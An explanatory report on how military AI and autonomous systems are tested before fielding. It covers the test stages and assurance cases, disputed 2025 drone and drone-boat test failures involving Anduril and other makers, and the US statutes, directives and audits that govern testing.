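# How Much Testing Military AI Systems Need Before They Are Fielded

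## What does it mean to test a military AI system?

Military AI systems are weapons, vehicles and staff tools in which software trained on data helps to see, steer or advise. Armed forces test them before *fielding* them, or giving them to units for real use. Suppose a drone crashes in one of these tests. The developer says the test succeeded because it revealed a fault that engineers can now fix. A critic says the crash is a warning, because the ministry has already ordered several hundred of the drones for the spring. Neither view is unreasonable, and real trials have led to the same dispute. To judge it, one has to know what kind of test it was and what decision the result was meant to inform.

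Different kinds of military AI systems fail in different ways. Image-recognition software for targeting may label a bus as a missile launcher. An autonomous vehicle, such as an uncrewed boat navigating a harbour, may hit something. A counter-drone interceptor, such as a small aircraft that steers itself into attack drones, may chase a bird instead. Decision-support software, which flags threats or suggests courses of action to a commander, may give bad advice that a hurried officer accepts. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports can invent a claim that appears in none of them.

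AI agents are the newest kind of military AI system. They are built on a language model and pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched an agent capability called Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

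Autonomy and AI are different things, though they are often mentioned together. A boat that follows preset waypoints is autonomous but may contain no learned software, while an image recogniser used by an analyst relies on learned software but has no autonomy. The Department of Defense (2025) publishes a separate guidebook for testing autonomous systems. AI systems are hard to test mostly because they contain learned software.

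### Software without a complete specification

A programmer who writes a fire-control program starts from a formula for the flight of a shell, so a tester can compare any output with the formula's answer. Engineers call this *verification*, which means checking that a system matches its specification. *Validation* means checking that a system does what its users need under the conditions of use. A program can pass verification and fail validation if its specification doesn't match what users need.

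Developers build learned software by showing a model many labelled examples, while a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (some vision models have hundreds of millions of them) until its outputs mostly match the labels. They don't give the model a formula for the task, and nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a picture a picture of a tank. This makes the software harder to verify, because most verification techniques need a specification to check against, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) concludes that engineers therefore catch fewer bugs in learning systems before release.

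Developers are responsible for some of the gap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many stopped writing down requirements because they believed machine learning was an entirely new kind of engineering. Safety requirements often exist already, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds them scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. A ministry can specify that a drone must never mark an ambulance as armour, but it cannot specify what an ambulance looks like from every angle, in every light, or half under a tree. So a mission can be well specified even when the recognition task the software performs is not.

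Mathematical proof has so far filled little of the gap in testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. When testers don't know the right output for a given input, they can partly make up for this by changing the input in a way that should make no difference and checking whether the output changes. If the software marks a truck in one picture but not in a slightly darker copy, one of the two results is wrong, even if testers don't know whether the object is a truck.

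Testers therefore have to rely mostly on trials, which are also less informative than they are for ordinary machines. Every system has an *operating envelope*, the stated conditions under which tests have shown that it works and forces are allowed to use it. For an aircraft, these might be ranges of altitude and speed and some limits on weather. Inside that envelope an aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly, so engineers can infer a lot about performance at 7,500 feet from good flights at 5,000 and 10,000. They also know from physics where to expect trouble, for example near the speed of sound. With many learned models, tiny changes in input can flip the output, the conditions that cause failures may be scattered through the middle of the envelope, and no theory predicts where they are. The Department of Defense therefore advises its testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.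 A conventional test plan with evenly chosen conditions may be enough to measure the average, but to find the worst case, testers have to use each result to choose the next input.

### One drone from the laboratory to the field

Imagine a small reconnaissance drone whose software marks armoured vehicles on its operator's screen.

Its first tests use labelled pictures and involve no flying. Developers train the model on one share of the pictures, tune it on a second (the validation set), and measure the finished model on a third (the test set), which they and the government testers both hold. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which gives procedures for operational tests of AI, adds a fourth set that the developers never see. It shares no pictures with the other sets and includes examples unlike those in training. Suppose this fourth set has 1,000 pictures, 200 of which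 show armour, and the model marks 190 as showing armour, 170 of them correctly. It has found 85 per cent of the pictures with armour (its *recall*), and 89 per cent of its marks are right (its *precision*).

Software that achieves the 80 per cent recall its specification requires has passed verification on that point, but it may still be of no use to a platoon. The test images may come from the wrong country or season, and the score may reward the wrong thing. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent alarm whose contract rewards only detection. Training then tends to increase false alarms, possibly until the device is unusable on a mission. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) asks engineers more generally to stop concentrating on how an algorithm performs in isolation.

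The next stage is simulation, where the drone can fly thousands of sorties in an afternoon, through smoke, between power lines or with its navigation signal jammed, and crashes destroy no hardware. This may reveal faults that appear only in rare combinations of conditions that no test range could stage. But the simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, and a learned model can react to features of real images that people do not notice and so never modelled. Small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can also produce behaviour that the real drone would not show. Testers usually address these problems by comparing simulated flights with real ones, but this works only where real flights have taken place. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), writing with the software engineer John Robert, conclude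 that simulation cannot yet fully replace live trials. Schmidt and Guertin both formerly headed the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon's test office, for short), which reviews US weapon testing independently of the programmes.

In a *developmental test*, engineers fly the real drone while they are still building it, to find and fix faults. This is often the first time that the parts run together. Developers may have lost some accuracy by compressing the model to fit the drone's small processor, and the processor may overheat. Many designs also pair the learned controller with a simpler, more dependable one, plus a monitor that switches between them. The switch can fail too. For example, if the monitor detects a problem half a second late, the drone may hit a tree. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the interaction between components can cause a failure even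 when each component meets its specification.

A crash during developmental testing does about as little harm as a real crash can. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should rethink its test safety rules because the failure of an uncrewed machine does not carry the same risk to life as that of a crewed one. Developmental tests are a poor guide to how the drone performs without its makers, because the people at the controls know how it behaves and often know where the target vehicles are parked.

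In an *operational test*, ordinary military users operate the drone under realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit to field. Realistic conditions include the people and systems around the drone as well as the terrain. In a passage on cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists what a representative trial may include: operators, maintainers, the help desk, training, tactics and every other system that exchanges data with the one under test. For AI, testers also look at whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it has left its envelope. If a tired corporal trusts every mark on the screen, that counts as part of the test result.

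Even a good operational test covers only a few weeks and a few places, with colleagues playing the enemy. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) warn that an AI model can reach level 7 of 9 on the scale defence agencies use to grade the maturity of technology and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Level 7 means that a prototype works in an operational environment.

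The last stage is limited fielding. A few units get the drone for restricted uses, such as daytime reconnaissance with no weapons tied to its marks, while testers monitor the data that come back. This is the first stage in which the drone faces real opponents and months of wear. The 2024 manual calls for testers to support this monitoring, to detect when incoming data drift away from earlier data, and to help make it possible to restore an older software version. Missed vehicles are harder to identify at this stage than on a test range, where somebody knows the position of every vehicle, and testers may never learn which ones the drone missed over a front line. The units that find faults are also already relying on the drone.

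Programmes seldom follow the five stages this neatly. Schmidt and Guertin want sound evidence from developmental tests to count towards operational findings earlier, partly because software now reaches forces faster than anyone can assess it. New versions also complicate testing, because retraining a model on new data changes its performance, and developers generally cannot predict by how much.

### Testing, evaluating and deciding

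Richard and colleagues separate three acts that people treat as one when they say a system "passed its tests". *Testing* means producing data about the system's behaviour under stated conditions. *Evaluation* means judging the data against stated criteria. The *decision to field* is based on that judgement together with military need, cost and time, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it.

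For the imagined drone, testing yields the fact that crews using it found 88 of 100 armoured vehicles, but only 5 of the 15 under camouflage netting. An evaluator with a criterion of 80 out of 100 passes it; an evaluator whose criteria include netted vehicles does not. The commander of a brigade that has no reconnaissance drones at all might accept it either way, and a commander with a better drone in the hangar might refuse it either way. None of these people need disagree about a single number. (US law and Pentagon policy set out what testing must come before the decision, and who reviews it.)

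Much of the argument over the crashed drone comes from confusing testing, evaluation and the decision to buy. "The test worked" is a claim about testing, and it may well be true if the crash yielded clear data on a fault. "The drone is not ready" is an evaluation, which requires a criterion. "They should not have bought it" is about the decision, which depends partly on things that no test measures. The developer can therefore be right that the test worked even if the critic is right that the drone should not have been bought.

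### The assurance case

Engineers connect the three acts with an *assurance case*, a documented argument that links test evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It has three parts. The *claim* states what must hold, the *evidence* is what testers have observed, and the *argument* explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service. For the drone, a very short one might run:

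> The software will help crews find at least four in five uncamouflaged armoured vehicles by day over open farmland, because ordinary crews found 83 of the 85 such vehicles in the operational test. That result should carry over to the brigade receiving the drone, because the brigade's ground, crew training and software version match those in the test.

The first sentence contains the claim and the evidence, and the second contains the argument, which is the easiest part to leave out. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases where a file has both claims and evidence but nobody has examined the link between them, so the file looks complete. If the developer retrains the model a week after the test, every figure in the example remains true, but the argument no longer holds because the brigade is getting different software from what was tested.

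The Department of Defense calls much the same thing an "assurance package". It should show that the model dependably does its job without doing undesirable things, and that the people working with it dependably use it correctly. How much evidence is enough depends on the risks and on who has to be convinced, so a map-reading aid and a missile seeker need very different packages.

How much a crash weakens the case for fielding a drone depends on whether investigators can find the cause. If the drone crashed in a gust stronger than any it had flown in before, the engineers can fix the controller and fly again, or they can limit their claim, and the drone's use, to calmer weather. Most of the earlier evidence still holds. If investigators cannot find the cause, they do not know which conditions to exclude, and the earlier successful flights become less reliable as evidence too.

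## Which test failures are in dispute, and how does each side read them?

Most of the public argument concerns Anduril, an American start-up founded in 2017. It makes drones, interceptors, an uncrewed fighter jet and Lattice, the command software that links and steers them, sometimes along with other firms' machines. In late November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* described a run of failures in Anduril's tests. The same week, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* added two crashes that nobody had reported before. Anduril responded with an essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built". Other makers' tests also went wrong that year, and in one a boat captain ended up in the water.

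### The boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice autonomy software in an exercise off California. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Journal article quoted in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. More than a dozen stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Drifting boats are a hazard to other vessels, and military crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said its people had handled the exercise safely.

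Four sailors disagreed in a routine follow-up report, complaining of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", the last roughly meaning that Anduril's representatives had misled the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Journal noted that such comments are unusual in this kind of report. Anduril says it fixed the software fault before testing resumed, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. That would mean someone corrected the configuration, but it doesn't show who vetted it or address the complaint about being misled.

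One could argue that the boats were right to stop after bad input, even though Anduril itself attributes the overnight tow to a software fault. Engineers often give a machine a safe state to fall back on when it receives a command it can't accept, and a boat that idles will usually do less harm than one that keeps moving without a valid command. But a stopped boat is only safe if everything else on the water can avoid it.

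Another Navy test that July was meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, but one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to the Reuters reporter David Jeans, who obtained videos of the collision. Based on the footage, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair and the one that hit it as BlackSea Technologies' 16-foot GARC, both of which are uncrewed.

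The worst near miss on the record had happened a few weeks earlier, on 23 June. Towboats were pulling GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off, when one lurched forward. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Autonomy mode had somehow come on, and the software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, required the drone to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which it couldn't do while under tow. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Then it turned and headed back towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his boat between the drone and the first captain, whom a third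 boat picked up three minutes after the incident began.

In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the captain declined medical attention. The Navy held a safety stand-down and preliminarily found that the drone had received "an inadvertent command". According to Manson, an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. (L3Harris said the operator wasn't one of its employees.) Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

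The remedy was a change to the boat, although the incident could be read as human error. One mistaken message had been enough to start the drone, and the captain towing it had no way to take control. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both the capsizing and the July collision came from software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million.

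In April 2026, Reuters revealed two more faults from 2025. During a series of Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. Marine Link, which carried the story, quotes a Navy safety report that also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* (2026) recounts how a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 cut 24 boats off from their operators for almost an hour. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied that the department uses multiple resilient systems for its network. The boats themselves may have had no faults in either test.

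### The aircraft and the Army's software

The Ghost X is a small uncrewed helicopter that Anduril sells for reconnaissance. In January 2025, during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, one spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem. It says that it fixed the problem, validated the fix and saw soldiers fly the Ghost X successfully in the same exercise. A spokesman for the 10th Mountain Division, which took part, told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions, though units wanted improvements, particularly to its power management in extreme cold.

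In August 2025, the engine of a Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, was damaged before a planned Air Force test flight in California. The Daily Upside calls the cause mechanical. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reports that a nail found after a ground run had damaged an engine, apparently in the same incident. If a nail caused the damage, the incident shows the need to keep the ground clean and has little to do with autonomy. Two months later, a Fury took off, flew its mission and landed without direct human control, according to the Anduril executive quoted in Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*.

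That same August, an Anvil, an interceptor that Anduril builds to stop hostile drones, crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, called the example absurd. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) summarises his two comparisons: the fire covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site, and Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is fair, since fires are a known risk at weapons ranges, but neither comparison explains why the interceptor crashed. The percentage implies a site of 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon, so either it refers to something larger than the ground under the test, such as the range's airspace, or someone misplaced a decimal point.

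The two crashes that Reuters uncovered took place in November 2025 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A military plane released an Altius, a winged drone that can conduct surveillance or carry munitions, to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards, a second Altius spiralled to the ground in a separate test. Reuters got these details from the Air Force's test summary. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed the demonstration but would not say more.

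In its essay, Anduril says its team paused an Altius demonstration after routine checks at a separate site revealed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil unsafely. It says the team fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. It isn't clear whether this was the Eglin demonstration. Even if it was, the recoil problem does not by itself explain why a drone already in the air spiralled into the ground.

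The last disputed case concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), new Army command software that Anduril is helping to build. An Army memo described security flaws in it. Anduril agrees that early security reviews found vulnerabilities, but says that they were in the testing environment and that its engineers corrected them within weeks. Such flaws hurt nobody during a test, but they could do great harm in service, because an intruder might read or alter the information that commanders act on. A review before fielding is about the best time to find them. Still, a repair to the testing environment covers only that environment, so the Army would have to check separately that the version its units receive has no such flaws.

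### Did the AI fail?

None of these failures has a published cause that involves a learned model's judgement. The Ghost X and the Fury had hardware faults. The boats had integration failures, either between systems made by different companies or between the systems and their operators. This classification is least certain for the May exercise, because "a software fault" could mean many things. NGC2 had security holes of a kind common in software without AI. The cause of the Altius and Anvil crashes is unknown.

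Public trackers of AI incidents give a different impression, but while they are useful for finding cases, they don't show what broke. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) lists object detection among the systems' tasks, and reasons that because the drones are AI systems, their crashes indicate "a failure of the AI systems". But a drone with a broken rotor will crash however good its software is. A second OECD entry, *AI Weapons Malfunctions and Escalation Risks at Anduril* (2026), has a machine-written summary that repeats the reports of the stopped boats and the fire. The AI Incident Database lists the June capsizing as incident 1561, although it began with a person sending the wrong message.

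These failures partly support each side. Engineers have long experience with rotors, radio links and interlocks, and a redesigned rotor tends to stay fixed, which helps Anduril's claim that its failures are the ordinary kind. But the failures reveal almost nothing about whether the recognition software, the hardest part to specify, works; an interceptor that crashes before it reaches its target, for example, yields no data on whether it can tell a drone from a bird.

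Integration failures can also be complex. The L3Harris software may have contained no learned model, but it followed a rule that made sense in open water and was dangerous under tow. More capable autonomy software will also meet conditions that its designers relied on procedures, rather than the system's design, to prevent.

### Anduril's case

"We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote in an essay, arguing that any company that tests hard enough will. The essay compares a bad day on the test range to SpaceX's Starship rocket exploding on launch. More than 200 Anduril engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. Some crashes are inevitable in that many tests, and a handful of them is weak evidence about the company without a count of the successes. Shannon Prior, a spokeswoman, told Reuters that Anduril pushes its systems "to the limit" to learn from them, and that test failures are an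 intentional part of the process.

If a company loses orders every time a test visibly fails, it will run gentler tests or keep quiet about the results, and the faults will turn up later, with soldiers nearby. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic, complained that the Journal had used an honest admission of failure against the people who made it. Anduril had also been volunteering some of its failures. Earlier that month it had posted a video of its new hovering drone, Omen, crashing into the dirt, captioned "developmental learnings". A Semafor journalist wrote in *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* that if the worst one could say of the company was that its products sometimes fail in testing, it was "doing very well".

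Anduril also points to how quickly it makes repairs: two days for the Altius launch tube, weeks for NGC2, and within a single exercise for the Ghost X. It says that large integration events, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for problems to surface. This is hard to dispute, since parts that work well alone can still fail together. The same defense would apply equally to BlackSea, Saronic and L3Harris.

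Anduril also cites the Ghost X's use by soldiers. One brigade of the 10th Mountain Division flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and, in Anduril's words, "performed 300 percent more effectively against the opposing force" than units without it. Thirteen Army units together flew it for more than 1,200 hours over a year. These figures are the best evidence Anduril offers, because they come from ordinary users rather than its own engineers. But the 300 percent figure compares the brigade with units that didn't have the drone, so it may show how useful aerial reconnaissance is, and even a drone that crashes fairly often can be very useful.

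Finally, Anduril argues that troops are far better off with an "85 percent solution" now than with a perfect one that reaches them too late. Others in Washington use the phrase too. RealClearWire's *Building the Arsenal of Freedom Can No Longer Wait* (2025) uses it to discuss how much risk the Pentagon's new acquisition rules should tolerate, and warns of a "window of maximum danger" that opens in 2027. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Fortune (2026) during the Iran war that American munitions stockpiles and production rates were "at a dangerous level". Anduril adds that it learned from the war in Ukraine, where jamming defeated its early drones, to update systems alongside the units using them.

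Later events lend the argument some support. Manson writes that at the time of the 2025 capsizing, the people running Replicator, the Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. In July 2026 Navy sailors drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the side of a decommissioned ship, and the device worked as designed, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) reports another sea trial of Lattice, lasting about three and a half hours off Long Beach, in which a 368-ton ship navigated autonomously, coordinated with other vessels and responded to system failures.

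Neither event comes close to repeating the conditions of the earlier failures. The GARC hit a hulk that did not manoeuvre or shoot back, and the Long Beach account comes from the two companies that ran the trial. Still, a programme that ignored its faults would be unlikely to get this far.

Anduril is less convincing on motive. The company finds it suspicious that the articles rely on the same incidents and even share factual errors, "almost as if they stem from common sourcing", and Schimpf has accused established contractors of fighting dirty. But even if a rival did tip off a reporter, the Air Force wrote the test summary and the sailors wrote their own report.

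### The critics' case

Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, a critical newsletter by an author with a military background, accepts Anduril's main point that test failures are part of the process. It objects to selling a system as ready for battle and then, when it crashes, explaining that it is still in development. The newsletter argues that a company may do research, supply a finished product, or even try out a product on troops as "beta testers", which it calls "brutal but defensible", but may not wait until after a failure to choose which of these it was doing.

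The Altius drone is the best example. Anduril has described it as battle-ready and has sent hundreds to Ukraine. In March 2025 Luckey credited the drones with destroying "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", and in August he delivered Taiwan's first batch in person. Taiwan's army says it received 131 Anduril drones that year. In November two Altius drones crashed in Florida, and Prior described test failures as natural.

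Anduril could reply that a mature drone can still be new in a particular role. The Altius comes in several models and can launch from the ground, the air or the sea. Its first release from a given aircraft is a developmental test of that pairing, however many times the drone has flown before. That reply may be right, though launching from the air was not new. Joint Forces' *US Army AH-64E Apache Anduril Altius 700 Launch* reports that Army aviators had made several successful airborne launches in September 2025. The dispute depends on whether the drones that crashed were the same model as the ones delivered to Taiwan, with the same software and launch method. If so, the crashes are evidence about a product already in service, but otherwise they may be evidence about a prototype.

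Critics also point out that the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Eglin demonstration. The timing is fairly weak evidence, because officials must have settled a purchase of that size well before the announcement. The purchase was also part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", so some of the money may pay for more trials. The timing does show that the order didn't depend on the result of that test.

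The objection to Anduril can also be made against BlackSea. At the time of the July collision, the GARC was in full production, the company had delivered more than 100, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million. But Manson notes that the June test was mainly of the autonomy software rather than the boats. A proven hull can carry unproven software, so the number of boats delivered doesn't show whether the hull or the software is ready.

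Warnings from users carry more weight than any of this. Reuters spoke to more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff and military officials. Defense Tech Signals cites operators who found that Lattice did not perform as advertised. Most of these people are anonymous, and some may have grudges. The four sailors' warning is harder to dismiss because they wrote it in the course of their duties, for their own service, months before it appeared in a newspaper. Their report is not a finding by investigators, and the Navy as an institution took a calmer view. But the sailors were there, and they objected to the company's conduct as well as the software's performance.

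The critics' last complaint is that Anduril does not publish success rates. Prior told Reuters that the Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius Drones Crash Twice* (2025) also pointed out that she didn't say how those flights ended, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Total flying hours give little weight to early failures, because a drone that drops to the ground on release adds only about a minute, while one that circles for three hours adds all three.

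### What outsiders cannot see

The most basic missing number is how many trials there were. Anduril cites thousands of tests a year across the company, and Prior refers to "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Neither says what counts as a test, which might be anything from a software check on a bench to a full mission with soldiers. Two crashes would be alarming in four air launches but a good record for a cheap drone in 400.

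No one has published the criteria for passing these tests. The Altius surveillance drone at Eglin hit the ground, which is a failure by any standard, but the boat exercise in May is harder to judge without criteria. The Navy's statement that it handled the exercise safely concerns how people behaved once the boats had stopped, while the sailors' warning concerns what the software might do next time. These could both be true, and without written criteria no one can tell whether the exercise as a whole succeeded.

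Missing information about software versions is the least visible gap in the evidence and possibly the most important. Every quick repair Anduril advertises changes the product, and whether earlier flying hours still count as evidence depends on what the repair affected. The 1,200 hours Army units flew with the Ghost X may cover one version or a dozen. The 131 drones in Taiwan may or may not have received whatever fix followed the crashes at Eglin.

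Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy would like to know how often a drone fails and in what weather. Ukraine's forces cite laws on state secrets when reporters ask about the performance of Anduril's equipment, and Taiwan's army declined to comment on its drones. The Pentagon may also know far more than it says. The Air Force wrote a test summary and the Navy collected its sailors' complaints, but the public learned of both only because reporters saw the documents. The lack of published figures therefore does not prove that officials bought these systems without seeing any figures.

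## What must be tested before fielding, and who checks?

The evidence American officials must see before they field a system depends on its cost, how they buy it and whether it can attack targets on its own. The rules also differ in how easily officials can set them aside. Only Congress can change a *statute*. A *directive* sets policy for the whole Department of Defense, but the department's leaders can rewrite it or allow exceptions. A *manual* gives procedures for carrying out policy, and a *memo* may only state what the leadership wants. These differences have mattered more since January 2026, when the Pentagon gave an internal board the power to waive requirements that slow AI, except those set by statute.

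### What Congress requires

Under title 10 of the US Code, the most expensive weapons programmes must complete an operational test before they can go beyond low-rate production (the small early batches that supply the test and get a factory running). One of the armed services' test agencies usually runs the test, using a plan approved by the Pentagon's test office. The office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A gun that hits its targets but jams every hour may be effective without being suitable. The manufacturer's staff can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count. A companion law requires live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see how its crew would fare, or fire a new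 munition at realistic targets.

Neither law requires the weapon to pass. Officials can order full production even after a damning report, once Congress has received it. They can also send a weapon to troops before the operational test is over, but the director must then report early. Congress requires the test before full production rather than before troops first use the weapon.

The law would also leave out many of the drones in the disputed tests. A programme normally counts as major only if its development will cost hundreds of millions of dollars or its procurement will cost billions. Neither the $160 million the Navy had committed to GARC boats nor the $50 million Altius purchase would be enough on its own. Smaller programmes go on the test office's oversight list only if someone there chooses to add them.

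These requirements were still law in June 2026. That month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the test office could still meet them (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The first version, from 2012, aimed to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive's list of possible causes included human error, degraded communications and coding errors as well as enemy hacking. Several of those causes occurred in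 the 2025 drone-boat tests.

The directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Together these must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. When developers change the software after operational testing, they must check that its safety features still work.

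Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden attack while a human supervises. An interceptor that protects a barracks from drones might be exempt, but it would still have to be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

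The Pentagon's January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through it, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. The directive would probably not cover the imagined reconnaissance drone, which marks armour but carries no weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, more targeting software would need the directive's tests, regardless of who or what fired the missile.

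The 2023 version appears to be still in force, though its replacement is overdue. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, listed it as the latest version. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by then or in the weeks after.

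### The manual and the tenets

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which calls for the hidden set of test pictures, turns these general demands into procedures but lets each programme set the required level of performance. The manual appears to remain in force, but less than six months after it came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered most civilian posts abolished at the test office that wrote it.

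The responsible-AI tenets are the weakest of the four layers. A 2021 memo set out six of them, which stress oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how the Pentagon follows the tenets, said the department has signalled that it wants them followed but has not made them an instruction. The review, published on 14 October 2026, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building with AI. The ten include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

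Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

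A team that has identified risks may simply have looked for them, and the four that reported none might be the ones to worry about. Some of the projects are also at an early stage, when requirements can still change. The three answers about monitoring are more troubling, because testers have to plan for monitoring before fielding. Unless someone arranges to collect data from the fielded system, nobody will see it leave its operating envelope. GAO selected the ten projects, so they can't show what share of the 300 has the same problems.

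The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help these teams, had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, Military Times reported. A working council on responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that gap that working together could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to staff the division properly and give the council a charter, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* noted. The department had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

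### Faster ways to buy

The law on major programmes also leaves out those on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a route Congress created in 2015 for prototypes that a service can field within five years and for proven technology that it can start producing quickly. These programmes don't legally count as major, whatever they cost, so they don't automatically need an independent operational test before full production. They still have to show that a prototype works in an operational environment, but Congress left most of the detail to the Pentagon.

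Two other routes are faster still. The urgent route meets needs from the field, normally within two years. The software route aims to deliver a usable version within a year of the first spending and at least one update a year after that. Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons on every route. Pentagon policy also calls for tests on all of them, but GAO found in December 2025 that the written policies for urgent and software purchases reflect good practice in iterative testing better than those for the middle tier.

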